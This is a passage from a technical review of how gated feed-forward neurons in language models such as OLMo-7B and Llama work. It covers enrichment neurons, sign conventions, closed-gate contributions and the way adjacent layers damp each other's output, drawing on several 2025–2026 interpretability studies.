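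The "well" neuron does much the same for "well" and belongs to the conditional class only because its gate–value cosine is 0.41 rather than 0.5. It is one of the double-checking neurons described earlier, so its gate doesn't test a separate condition. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the threshold between conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary.

The "when" neuron's value vector d points away from "when", so the neuron promotes the word by subtracting d. The gate opens if "when" is missing from the stream, and u·x is negative if words such as "timing" and "dates" are present. If both conditions hold, the coefficient is negative and the neuron promotes "when". If the time-related words are missing too, the coefficient is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further.

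The neuron's lowest coefficient came on the final "at" in "puts you on multiple webpages at", which the text oddly follows with "as soon as". The page seems to be a machine-made paraphrase that replaced the "once" in "at once" with a synonym. Many of the neuron's other extreme examples are also on "at" where "at once" would fit.

The six neurons in these case studies are not typical of the model. They all come from its last four layers, because neurons that clearly favour or suppress particular tokens are concentrated there. Conditional enrichment neurons are most common in much earlier layers. Five of the six also have gate–up cosines with absolute values between 0.45 and 0.72, whereas most neurons have cosines near zero. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that their interpretations may not carry over to earlier layers or to less interpretable neurons.

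Gerstner and Schütze also looked briefly at a few dozen other neurons, some in early layers. One conditional enrichment neuron in layer 4 activates on "Massachusetts", and its weight vectors resemble the input embeddings of "Massachusetts" and "Boston". Others in the same layer activate on "Italy", "Egypt" or "Thailand" and have similarly related vectors. They call most of these checks quick and dirty, but the checks are the closest the study comes to showing what conditional enrichment neurons, the largest class, do in the layers where they are most common.

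### A memory that returns part of its key

In Geva and colleagues' example of a key for periods of time, the value adds the word "while", which the key didn't contain. In the "review" neuron, the key and the value are both about "review", so the neuron strengthens a prediction that an earlier part of the model must have made. Describing this neuron as a key with a value is formally correct, but it suggests that the neuron retrieves new information when it mostly amplifies what is already there.

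Conditional enrichment neurons in general are best described as somewhere between retrieval and amplification. If the up–value cosine is 0.6, 36% of the value's squared length strengthens or weakens the component along u, and the other 64% is orthogonal to u. The orthogonal part could well be retrieved information, such as a link from a country to its capital. We can't tell from the cosines, because they measure how much of d is new, not what the new part means.

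A key and value can be related in meaning even when their cosine is low. For example, one orthogonal output neuron in the first layer of OLMo-7B has three weight vectors that all resemble smartphone-related tokens. An orthogonal output neuron in layer 29 is a better example of a lookup. Both of its input vectors respond to "YouTube", while its value vector suppresses "YouTube" itself and promotes words such as "views", "channels" and "subscribe". More than half of OLMo-7B's neurons are in this class, so many neurons could work as the original reading suggests.

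Projecting d onto the vocabulary is unlikely to reveal the role of most neurons. Gerstner and Schütze also applied an older classification to OLMo-7B, based mainly on how a neuron's value vector affects the output tokens. With their strict thresholds, it assigned a role to only 2,735 neurons, under 1% of the total, including 227 of the 121,673 typical conditional enrichment neurons.

### Does training match values to their keys?

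A neuron's input and value vectors could have a high cosine only because all of the layer's input and value vectors lie near the same few directions. Almost any value vector would then resemble almost any input vector. To test for this, one can shuffle the value vectors among the layer's neurons and check whether the cosines stay high.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, ran a test of this kind. They trained ungated GELU models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters, and a SwiGLU family of about 124 million for comparison. For each layer, they calculated how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate of the input. These responses form a square matrix, which is more symmetric when neurons write along, or directly against, the directions they respond to. They then shuffled the values among the neurons 999 times. In every training run of both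 designs, the trained pairing gave a more symmetric matrix than every shuffled one, although the gap was only about a third as large with SwiGLU as with GELU. Crowding can't explain the result, because shuffling leaves both sets of vectors unchanged.

In another experiment, they shuffled the values of their smallest ungated models partway through training and then let training continue. Each key's new value turned back towards the value that key had in an undisturbed run, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.2 to 0.6 with it. The keys barely moved. For all but the latest shuffle, the final loss was within 0.004 of the undisturbed run's, so these models can do about as well with different pairings of keys and values. Training seems to fit values to keys, at least in small ungated models.

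Oh and colleagues also measure whether a neuron strengthens or weakens what it reads, which the symmetry test doesn't show. They find the direction in which a small change to the residual stream would raise the neuron's coefficient fastest, average it over many tokens, and take its dot product with d. They call the neuron "opposed" if the result is negative. In the 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons were opposed, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons with the strongest coupling in each layer, 98.5% were opposed.

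This seems to contradict Gerstner and Schütze, who found that enrichment is the norm in early-middle layers. Part of the difference may come from comparing ungated models with gated ones. But Oh and colleagues also measured OLMo-1B, which is gated, and there the disagreement comes from closed gates.

### What the weights leave out

For a SwiGLU neuron, the direction that raises the coefficient fastest is

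SiLU(g·x) u + (u·x) SiLU′(g·x) g

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. In an idealised conditional enrichment neuron, g is perpendicular to d, so only the first term affects the dot product with d. If the gate is open, SiLU(g·x) is positive and the neuron strengthens what u reads, as its weights suggest. If the gate is closed, SiLU(g·x) is slightly negative and the same neuron weakens it.

The first layer of OLMo-1B is an extreme case. Only 0.5% of its neurons are opposed when judged by the up and value vectors alone, but 99.5% are when judged by the averaged response. In the middle layers, 60% to 80% of neurons are opposed even by the first measure, so closed gates explain much less of the opposition there.

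The mismatch developed during training. After 4 billion tokens, the two methods agreed on the sign for 80% of neurons in the early layers, but by the end of training they agreed for only 17%. Over the same period, the share of neurons in the first quarter of the layers whose gates were closed on average rose from 18% to 84%. When Oh and colleagues left out the contributions from tokens with closed gates, agreement rose to 90–92% in every gated model they checked.

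Gerstner and Schütze found a related pattern when they ran OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens for GLUScope. Neurons with a higher up–value cosine tend to have their gates open less often. They describe this negative correlation as strong but don't give a coefficient. So the neurons whose weights look most like enrichment have their gates closed more of the time, and when their gates are closed they do the opposite of enrichment. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) reports this reversal across ten gated models.

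An average over tokens can hide what a neuron does when its gate is open. Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron has g·x = −1 on 95% of tokens and g·x = 3 on the other 5%. The average of SiLU(g·x) is −0.11, so the neuron counts as opposed. But when the gate is open, the neuron strengthens u with a factor of 2.86, more than ten times the size of the weakening on other tokens. The neuron is therefore classed as opposed by its average response, even though its strong responses are enrichment. Strong responses are the more natural ones to describe in the key-value reading, but the weak ones may still have a combined effect.

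### Are these neurons responsible for factual recall?

Geva, Bastings and colleagues argued in 2023 that recalling a fact begins with enrichment, in which feed-forward layers write concepts related to the subject into the residual stream at the subject's position. Gerstner and Schütze propose that conditional enrichment neurons produce much of this enrichment, because they are most common in roughly the layers where it happens and they write something similar to what they read.

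The layer-4 neurons for countries and places fit the proposal. The correlation with closed gates also fits, perhaps surprisingly. If a neuron adds information about Massachusetts, its gate should rarely open, because most text isn't about Massachusetts.

But matching layers are weak evidence. Even in layers 7–11 of Llama-3.2-3B, about half of the neurons have orthogonal outputs, and those could also be writing the related facts. In one respect they are better candidates, since an attribute the stream doesn't yet contain might lie in a direction the neuron doesn't read. High cosines could also serve a purpose unrelated to facts, such as keeping a useful signal strong relative to what later layers add.

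Gerstner and Schütze proposed the link without testing it, and they left ablation experiments, in which researchers switch neurons off, to future work. Gerstner's 2026 follow-up with other colleagues focuses on neurons that weaken what they read. A convincing test would switch off the conditional enrichment neurons in those layers and, separately, an equal number of orthogonal output neurons that make contributions of similar length. If the proposal is right, switching off the conditional enrichment neurons should do more damage to the related concepts at the subject's position and to the model's answers about the subject.

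Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some indirect support. They found that many neurons usually have to be switched off before a model gets a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This makes it more plausible that recall relies on many neurons writing related concepts. But Gerstner and Schütze's proposal depends on a neuron's value vector resembling its own up vector, and a neuron can write a related concept without that resemblance.

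## What does it mean when a value vector is subtracted?

A ReLU neuron never subtracts its value vector, and a GELU neuron can subtract at most 0.17 times that vector. If one such neuron strongly raises the score of the word "again", the layer needs another neuron whose value vector points away from the word to lower the score by a comparable amount.

A SwiGLU neuron can do both jobs, because an open gate lets a negative up projection through at full size. Since any number t equals max(0, t) − max(0, −t), the neuron's contribution can be rewritten as

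SiLU(g·x)(u·x)d = SiLU(g·x) · [max(0, u·x) d + max(0, −u·x)(−d)]

The brackets contain two ReLU memories that share a gate. One has key u and value d, and the other has key −u and value −d. The texts that trigger them may have little in common, but their output vectors always point in exactly opposite directions. If we count the two memories separately, a gated layer with two thirds as many neurons as the ungated layer it replaces has a third more memories, although they come in tied pairs.

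### The four sign combinations

The gate pre-activation and the up projection can each be positive or negative. Reversing the signs of both u and d doesn't change what the neuron writes, and the last column shows how the same input would be labelled after that reversal.

| Gate | Up projection | Coefficient | Effect | Label after reversing u and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | positive | positive, any size | adds d | open, negative |
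| open | negative | negative, any size | subtracts d | open, positive |
| closed | positive | negative, at most 0.28 times the size of u·x | subtracts a little of d | closed, negative |
| closed | negative | positive, at most 0.28 times the size of u·x | adds a little of d | closed, positive |

In GeGLU, the limit for closed gates is 0.17 instead of 0.28. The coefficient's sign doesn't show which combination of gate state and up-projection sign produced it. A coefficient of 0.5 could come from an open gate with a positive up projection or a closed gate with a negative one, and the two cases can involve very different texts.

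### Fixing the sign

The labels depend on the orientation of u and d, so "this neuron's activation is mostly positive" has no meaning until someone chooses an orientation. GLUScope, the neuron browser that Gerstner and Schütze released in February 2026, preprocesses the weights before it reports any signs. Its paper refers to their earlier work for the details, but the "again" neuron from earlier sections shows the effect.

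Its label is 31.9634, for neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B, the last layer when counting from zero. In their 2025 analysis, Gerstner and Schütze found that −d was closest to "again" and that g and u had a cosine of −0.72. In GLUScope, d itself is closest to "again", and g and u are similar, both pointing towards "minus again". The preprocessing evidently flipped the signs of u and d. It probably does this whenever the cosine between g and u is negative, so that the cosine is never negative afterwards. A rule that makes d point towards the tokens it affects most would give the same result for this neuron. However, Oh and colleagues describe the weight comparison in Gerstner's follow-up paper as having "the gate's sign gauged away", which fits a rule based on the gate.

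Under this rule, one would expect a positive coefficient from the weights, because similar vectors tend to give projections with the same sign. But for most neurons in trained models, the cosine between g and u is close to zero. If it is 0.005, a little more training could make it −0.005, and the rule would then swap all the neuron's positive and negative labels even though its behaviour had barely changed.

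The convention suggested earlier makes u·x positive on average when the gate is open. It requires running the model on text, but it reflects how the neuron behaves. The two conventions almost certainly disagree about neuron 31.9634, since its up projection in GLUScope is usually negative when its gate is open. Under the convention based on the average, its value vector would be "minus again".

### The "again" neuron

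To build GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B-0424 on 45,734 texts from Dolma, the model's training data. They cut each text off at 1,024 tokens, which left about 20 million tokens. For every neuron, they counted how often each sign combination occurred and recorded averages and extremes for g·x, SiLU(g·x), u·x and the coefficient. They also kept the 16 strongest examples for each combination, with no text appearing twice in a list. The run took about five days on one GPU. The dataset covers every neuron, though the website shows only a few selected ones.

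The table gives the results for neuron 31.9634, in GLUScope's orientation.

| Gate, up projection | Share of tokens | Most extreme coefficient | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open, positive | see below | 3.48 | raises it | no obvious pattern |
| open, negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | lowers it | next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| closed, positive | see below | not given in the paper | lowers it slightly | no obvious pattern |
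| closed, negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | raises it | "again" comes next or would fit, as after "once" |

The two combinations with a positive up projection make up the remaining 15%. These shares are far from what the angle between g and u would produce if inputs were spread evenly. In that case, the gate would be open and the up projection negative only 12% of the time, and both projections would be negative 38% of the time. Real residual-stream vectors are not spread evenly, so this angle is a poor guide to how often a neuron subtracts its value.

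Although d points towards "again", the neuron lowers the word's score at more than two thirds of tokens. Most of this subtraction probably has little effect, because "again" is rarely a likely next word. If a token has a probability of 1%, raising its score by 3 increases the probability to about 17%, while lowering its score by 3 reduces the probability by less than one percentage point, to 0.05%.

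Subtraction matters more when the token is a serious candidate for the next word. For example, "again" may be a serious candidate where the next word is actually "meanwhile" or "instead". According to Gerstner and Schütze, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found a similar pattern in ungated GPT-2 models, where neurons that suppress a set of tokens seem to activate when one of those tokens is plausible but not certain.

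In the closed-gate examples that fit "again", g and u both point towards "minus again", so two negative projections mean that the word is already present in the residual stream. The neuron then adds more of it. The most extreme of these texts has a coefficient of 1.58, which a closed gate can produce only if u·x is −5.7 or lower, so the up vector must respond strongly there. Since this is the last layer, no later layer can process what the neuron writes, and the direction of its effect on "again" is fairly certain.

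The size of the effect is less certain because GLUScope records activations without switching neurons off. The 16 examples are also only the neuron's strongest activations among the roughly 3.5 million tokens in this combination, and the rest could be much less orderly.

### Value vectors for success and failure

When a neuron subtracts the value vector for "again", it lowers that word's score without clearly promoting another word. Subtracting a value vector can also promote something with the opposite meaning. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, found value vectors of this second kind while studying how a model checks its own answers.

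They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has SwiGLU layers, to solve arithmetic puzzles such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The trained model writes out one attempt after another and marks each as "this works" or "not 28". At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the residual stream whether the model had found a solution. They then picked the 50 value vectors closest to the classifier's "solved" direction and the 50 closest to its "unsolved" direction.

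The table lists some of the tokens nearest to five of these vectors and to their opposites. Many of the originals are Chinese.

| Layer and neuron | Near d | Near −d |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 8233 | correctly, appropriate, accurately | wrong, incorrect, invalid |
| 27, 10388 | optimism, relief, ".isSuccess" | failure, bad, mistake |
| 27, 4971 | inefficient, failed, disadvantage | successfully, smooth, success |
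| 27, 9766 | impossible, neither, doesn't exist | might, maybe, sometimes |
| 26, 744 | failed, not enough, can't reach | careful, sufficient, enough |

The selection method makes these opposites more likely. Training a two-way classifier of this kind pushes its two direction vectors in exactly opposite directions. A value vector close to "unsolved" therefore tends to point away from "solved", and reversing it tends to produce words for success. A random sample of value vectors might contain far fewer antonyms.

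Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these vectors. They switched off the "solved" vectors in the second half of the network on 300 puzzles that the model had solved and confirmed. The model then sometimes failed to confirm its correct answer, and it failed more often when they switched off the "unsolved" vectors as well. This is surprising, because removing the "unsolved" vectors should make it easier to confirm a success.

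Their explanation is that the "unsolved" neurons are inactive when an answer is correct, and that an inactive SiLU gives a small negative number instead of zero. The neurons therefore subtract a little "failure", which pushes the model towards "success". Switching them off removes this push.

For a SwiGLU neuron, this explanation is incomplete because u·x also affects the sign. A closed gate gives a negative coefficient only if u·x is positive. An open gate with a negative u·x also gives a negative coefficient, which could be much larger in magnitude. Recording the two projections separately would show which of these happens. The second test also switched off twice as many vectors as the first, and the experiment had random controls for attention heads but not for value vectors, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more of the model.

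Another result is better evidence that one neuron can work in both directions. When Lee and colleagues switched off three attention heads in layer 17 that help the model compare its result with the target number, the model almost always failed to recognise correct answers. The coefficients of the top "solved" neurons mostly fell to near zero, and often below it. Neurons whose coefficients became negative were subtracting the "success" they had previously added, as expected if their value vectors represent a scale from failure to success. Switching off the heads is an artificial change, though, so it would be useful to see the same reversal on ordinary incorrect attempts.

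### One concept, opposite concepts or unrelated ones?

The "again" neuron raises or lowers one concept. The value vectors for success and failure have a recognisable concept at each end. A third possibility is that the texts with very positive and very negative up projections are unrelated. A neuron could respond to two unrelated concepts that happened to point in roughly opposite directions, as long as it was useful to write d for one and −d for the other.

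All three patterns may occur. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives separate descriptions for the positive and negative activations of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Both descriptions of neuron 10088 in layer 31 concern pronouns, while those of neuron 13110 in the same layer look unrelated. But a short description can miss a connection that would be obvious from the texts it summarizes.

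In many neurons, one sign may matter much more than the other. Gerstner and Schütze found that the largest positive and negative coefficients in their case studies often differed greatly in size, and that the larger one was often easier to interpret, as with the "review" neuron. For such a neuron, it may be a mistake to look for meaning in the negative side, which could be mostly noise that training put little pressure on the model to remove.

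The broadest evidence comes from Avrahamy and colleagues, who wrote separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. They split the up vector's token groups by sign and combined each half with all of the gate vector's token groups. They chose this method over three alternatives after comparing the descriptions each produced. On 150 randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its descriptions beat those based on the highest-activating texts in 63–69% of comparisons where the test texts activated the neuron moderately.

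This suggests that separating the signs is useful for ordinary neurons as well as hand-picked ones, although the winning method also differed from its rivals in other ways. The result doesn't show how often the two sides are related, because both descriptions of a neuron draw on the same gate vector and will share some content automatically.

Kong and colleagues found that, in a selected group of neurons, reversing the sign of SiLU's negative outputs did more harm than setting them to zero. This result is also less informative than it appears, because changing −0.2 to 0.2 is twice as large a change as changing it to zero, so one would expect more harm even if the sign had no special meaning.

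There is good evidence that a neuron can use both signs, but no reliable estimate of how many neurons do, or of how often the two sides are related. GLUScope's dataset could help provide these estimates for OLMo-7B. One could sample neurons at random, list the texts that produce each neuron's strongest positive and negative activations while its gate is open, and ask judges whether the two lists are related. The judges would also need to see pairs of lists from different neurons, to measure how often unrelated texts seem related. To test whether both sides matter, one could set only the positive coefficients to zero, then only the negative ones in a separate run, and compare how much the model's performance drops.

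### What the top tokens leave out

A neuron with a negative coefficient promotes the tokens at the bottom of its value vector's ranking. These tokens can be much more or much less meaningful than the ones at the top.

When a value vector is subtracted, its top tokens alone don't show whether the neuron suppresses one word or replaces it with its opposite. For example, suppose one invented value vector gives "again" a score of 0.6 and every other token a score between −0.1 and 0.1. Another gives "correct" 0.6 and "wrong" −0.6, with the remaining tokens close to zero. Both have one clear top token. With a coefficient of −5, the first vector lowers the score of "again" by 3 and changes no other token's score by more than 0.5. The second lowers "correct" by 3 and raises "wrong" by 3.

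This problem has a simpler form in ungated models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) sorted neurons by the shape of their vocabulary projections. It looked for high kurtosis, which means that a few tokens have scores far from the rest. The paper calls such a neuron a prediction neuron if those scores are mostly high (positive skew) and a suppression neuron if they are mostly low (negative skew). A suppression neuron's top tokens may look random because it mainly affects the lowest-scoring tokens.

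In GPT-2, the sign of the skew is enough to distinguish "prediction" neurons from "suppression" neurons because large coefficients are always positive. In a gated model, reversing the signs of u and d reverses the skew but leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so the same neuron can be a "prediction" neuron in one orientation and a "suppression" neuron in the other. The projection can therefore show that a gated neuron affects only a few tokens, but determining whether it usually raises or lowers them requires the coefficients.

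Reading both ends of the projection still describes only the neuron's direct effect on the output. Oh and colleagues found that most neurons in their ungated models act mainly through neurons in later layers, and that few noticeably change the next-token scores directly. If the same is true of gated models, the effect of subtracting d in a middle layer depends mostly on which later neurons respond to that direction. Interpreting the subtraction would then require comparing d with the gate and up vectors of later layers as well as with the output embedding.

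## Does a neuron with a closed gate still do anything?

In a ReLU layer, a key that doesn't match the input retrieves nothing, because a negative k·x gives a coefficient of exactly zero. Kong and colleagues point out that many studies of newer models keep this assumption, interpreting a neuron by its large positive activations and treating negative ones as if they had no effect.

In SwiGLU and GeGLU layers, a neuron with a closed gate still makes a small contribution to the output. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a given token in ten gated models. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, that means more than 6,000 contributions that a ReLU gate would have set to zero. Two lines of research suggest that models depend on these contributions.

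### How much gets through

| g·x | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.0001 |
| −8 | 0 | −0.003 | practically 0 |

A closed gate lets the most through when its input is only a little below zero. SiLU reaches its minimum at an input of about −1.28, and GELU at about −0.75. For more negative inputs, both functions rise back towards zero, so a gate that is far from matching has an output close to zero.

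The gate's output multiplies u·x, which can be large. A SwiGLU neuron with g·x = −1 and u·x = 5 has a coefficient of −1.34, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.73 of an open neuron with both projections equal to 1.

For inputs between −0.5 and −2.5, SiLU stays between −0.19 and −0.28. A neuron whose g·x is in this range writes roughly −0.24(u·x)d, however g·x varies. The neuron then acts as a small linear map with its sign reversed, rather than as a lookup. An ungated neuron can't do this. A GELU neuron also writes a small negative multiple of its value when its key doesn't match, but the size of that multiple depends on the same k·x that determines the match. In a gated neuron, the output still depends on the input through the up vector after the gate has closed.

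A closed gate could therefore pass on two kinds of information: how far the gate is from opening, and what the up vector detects.

### Grammar in the closed gates of a few neurons

Kong and colleagues tested whether models use the negative side by removing it from a small set of neurons, the ones mentioned earlier whose g·x is distributed least like a bell curve. To find these neurons, they rescaled each neuron's values to mean zero and variance one and measured the Wasserstein distance from a bell curve, which is the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The neurons with the largest distances tend to give very different values to similar inputs.

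They then took the top 1% of neurons in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, and replaced each negative g·x with zero.

One control made the same change to a random 1% of neurons. The other changed the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve. Raising perplexity as much as the main edit did required changing 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

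Two of the tests, BLiMP and TSE, consist of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. The last row for each model is the unweighted average of eight other tests, which cover science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

| Model and test | Unedited | Top 1% | Matched control | Random 1% |
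|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral, other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

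In Llama and Mistral, editing the top 1% of neurons lowers TSE scores nearly to chance and the other scores only slightly, while the matched control edit largely preserves TSE scores but lowers the others by 8 to 11 points. This is good evidence that the selected neurons do something specific when their gates are closed, because a general loss of quality would have hurt both sets of tests under both edits.

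In Qwen, the top 1% still hurts grammar more than the control does, but it also does slightly more damage on the other tests. "Grammar" is a broad word for these results, since TSE covers only three constructions: agreement between subject and verb, reflexive pronouns, and words like "ever" that need a negative context. On BLiMP, which covers 13 categories, the drop is between 2 and 5 points.

More detailed results fit the grammatical interpretation. In Llama, the extra prediction error fell mostly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, and hardly on nouns or ordinary verbs. The early layers mattered most, and editing only the first four raised the error on words like "ever" by about 20%.

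### What do those neurons pass on?

Kong and colleagues argue that the information lies in how negative the neuron's value is before the activation function. Their best example comes from Pythia 1.4B, an ungated GELU model. They looked for pairs of similar inputs to which one neuron gave very different values, such as the tokens "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both values were negative. After GELU, the very negative value is almost zero while the mildly negative one isn't, so the neuron's outputs for the two tokens still differ.

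This is less common in Llama, the gated model they checked, where most of the separated pairs had one positive and one negative value. The edit did more damage in layers with more pairs on the negative side, but Kong and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because setting negative values to zero merges exactly those pairs.

In a gated model, the edit also removes everything the up vector was passing through the closed gates, so the grammatical information could have been in u·x. Replacing each neuron's negative gate outputs with their average instead of zero would test this. If grammar survived, u·x would be carrying the information. If it collapsed again, the degree of mismatch between the input and the gate vector would matter.

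The sign seems to matter as well. When Kong and colleagues reversed the negative outputs of the top 2% of neurons, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, whereas setting them to zero only about doubled it in Llama and Mistral. Reversing an output changes it twice as much as zeroing it, as discussed earlier, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap by itself. Tripling the negative outputs would be a fairer comparison, since it changes them as much as reversing does but keeps their sign. Deleting these neurons' positive outputs did more harm than deleting their negative ones, so even they contribute more when their gates are open.

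Gerstner's 2026 follow-up with other colleagues studies another group of neurons, those whose value vector opposes their up vector. These neurons weaken what they read while the gate is open. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the follow-up finds that they have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. The sign flips there too, so a closed neuron of this type slightly strengthens what it reads. Gerstner and Schütze had already described such a reversal in the "again" neuron.

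### Layers that write against each other

Most closed neurons belong to neither group, and each has little effect on its own. Clamping a random 1% changed no score in the table by more than 0.3 points. Together they have a larger effect, which was discovered through a puzzle about whole layers.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, counting attention and feed-forward output together. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average cosine between one layer's contribution and the next was about −0.2, whereas it should be zero or positive if layers only added information. This held in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not GPT-2 or Phi), mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. Contributions from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

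The opposition develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no clear sign of it 5% of the way through pretraining, but it was visible in the middle layers by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes those that don't suit the context. The token "202", which has some of the most opposition in Llama 3.1 8B, could be the start of a year, an area code or part of a price, so a layer might write all three and the next might remove two. Other tokens with high counts include line breaks, brackets and parts of dates, whose meaning also depends on context. A line break averaged 12.4 opposed pairs of layers, and "sustainability" averaged 7.6. The marker that opens a text, which has no context, averaged zero. The count also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

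These patterns are compatible with rejection, but they don't show that the next layer removes the wrong features in particular. Patrawala and colleagues say they didn't test that directly.

### Rejection or leak?

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this and found little sign of rejection. They first split the next layer's output into two parts by running the layer again with the previous layer's contribution removed from its input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the layer then wrote 0.204 times the missing contribution in the same direction. With the contribution present, it wrote 0.393 less, a reduction they call "damping", which gives −0.189. The two layers oppose each other because the damping is larger than the 0.204 the layer writes without the contribution.

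If the next layer were rejecting content, a vector without that content should be damped much less. So Dam and Gopalakrishnan put other vectors of the same length in the contribution's place. The actual contribution was damped only 1.11 to 1.26 times as much as a random direction in nine of the ten models, and no more than one in the tenth. In the six models with clear opposition, it breaks down as follows:

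| Part of the opposition | Share |
|---|---|
| Damping that any random direction gets | 55–70% |
| Extra damping of directions the previous layer tends to write in | 26–41% |
| Damping specific to what it wrote at this token | −2% to 12% |

Only the last row could reflect a judgement about this particular text. The middle row might count as rejection in a weaker sense, since it describes a constant tendency to undo some of whatever the previous layer writes, regardless of whether a feature is right or wrong.

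They also examined the parts of each contribution, which is a sum over neurons (plus attention). Some of a layer's neurons make the model's next prediction worse, while others make it better. A layer that rejects mistakes should remove more of the harmful parts. In seven models, the layers damped harmful and helpful parts at nearly the same rate, with a ratio between 0.98 and 1.02. To check that the test could detect a difference, they added an artificial mechanism that removed a quarter of the most harmful parts, and the test detected it in every model. The real layers behaved as if they removed at most 0.6% in six models and 6.4% in OLMo-1B.

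Patrawala and colleagues based another argument for selectivity on the layer's response to small changes in its input. They found that the layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated this analysis with the contribution from a different token of the same text. A similar share of directions was nearly cancelled (41%, against 37% for the actual contribution), but fewer were reinforced (16% against 29%). Much of the pattern therefore appears regardless of what the layer has just read.

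### How closed neurons produce damping

As explained in the section on weights, an idealised conditional enrichment neuron with a closed gate weakens the stream's component along its up vector u. At g·x = −1, it removes 27% of that component, whether or not the component is related to the text.

Real neurons don't fit this pattern exactly, but in the layers Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, 53% to 91% of them have a value vector that points at least slightly along the up vector. They call these neurons "strengthening" because, when open, they strengthen the input's component along the up vector. Thousands of them are closed at once, and their up vectors point in many directions, so the layer shrinks a small push in almost any direction. A feed-forward layer removes about 46% of a small push in a random direction in Llama-3.2-1B, and about 26% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

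To find which neurons damped the previous layer's contribution, each layer's neurons were divided into four groups by whether the gate was open and whether the neuron was strengthening or weakening. Strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping.

A group's share of the damping can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons amplify what they read, which counts as negative damping. Suppose closed strengthening neurons damp a contribution by 0.19, open strengthening neurons amplify it by 0.06, and open weakening neurons damp it by 0.02. The total damping is 0.19 − 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.15, so the closed strengthening neurons' share is 0.19/0.15, or 127%.

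This account also helps with the question of why a layer would erase information before more than one later layer could use it, which puzzled Patrawala and colleagues. Feed-forward layers damp a contribution from two layers back at 90–95% of the rate at which they damp one from the previous layer. By then, however, the layer in between has usually removed some of the contribution, and attention is writing more in the same direction, so the opposition largely disappears from the totals even though the damping is still there.

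### Taking the closed side away

To test directly whether the opposition depends on negative gate values, Dam and Gopalakrishnan set those values to zero in one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the damping fell from 0.336 to −0.010, and the cosine between the two layers' contributions rose from −0.184 to −0.029. In Llama-3.2-1B, the damping fell from 0.497 to −0.032, and the cosine rose from −0.222 to 0.032. For comparison, they randomly dropped a matching amount of activation from open gates, and the layers opposed each other even more.

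As they acknowledge, this result mostly follows from how the neurons were grouped, because removing the neurons that do the damping is bound to remove the damping. A model that could keep learning might rebuild it by other means, so they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on another 249 million tokens while gradually scaling its negative gate values to zero. They also trained a second copy on the same text without the scaling.

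| After further training | Damping | Cosine between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative values kept | 0.320 | −0.170 |
| Negative values removed | −0.002 | 0.021 |

The open neurons didn't take over. Training one pair of models on another 118 million tokens made almost no difference. In a single run with Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine ended at 0.148, compared with −0.181 for the unchanged copy.

The edited models predicted text worse, by 0.165 nats per token for Qwen and 0.341 for Llama, which raised perplexity by about 18% and 41%. Any damage might disrupt the relation between layers, so Dam and Gopalakrishnan also trained two Qwen models that kept the negative values but lost as much quality in other ways. One had random open gates dropped, and the other had open gates capped. Both still showed the opposition, with cosines of −0.175 and −0.218.

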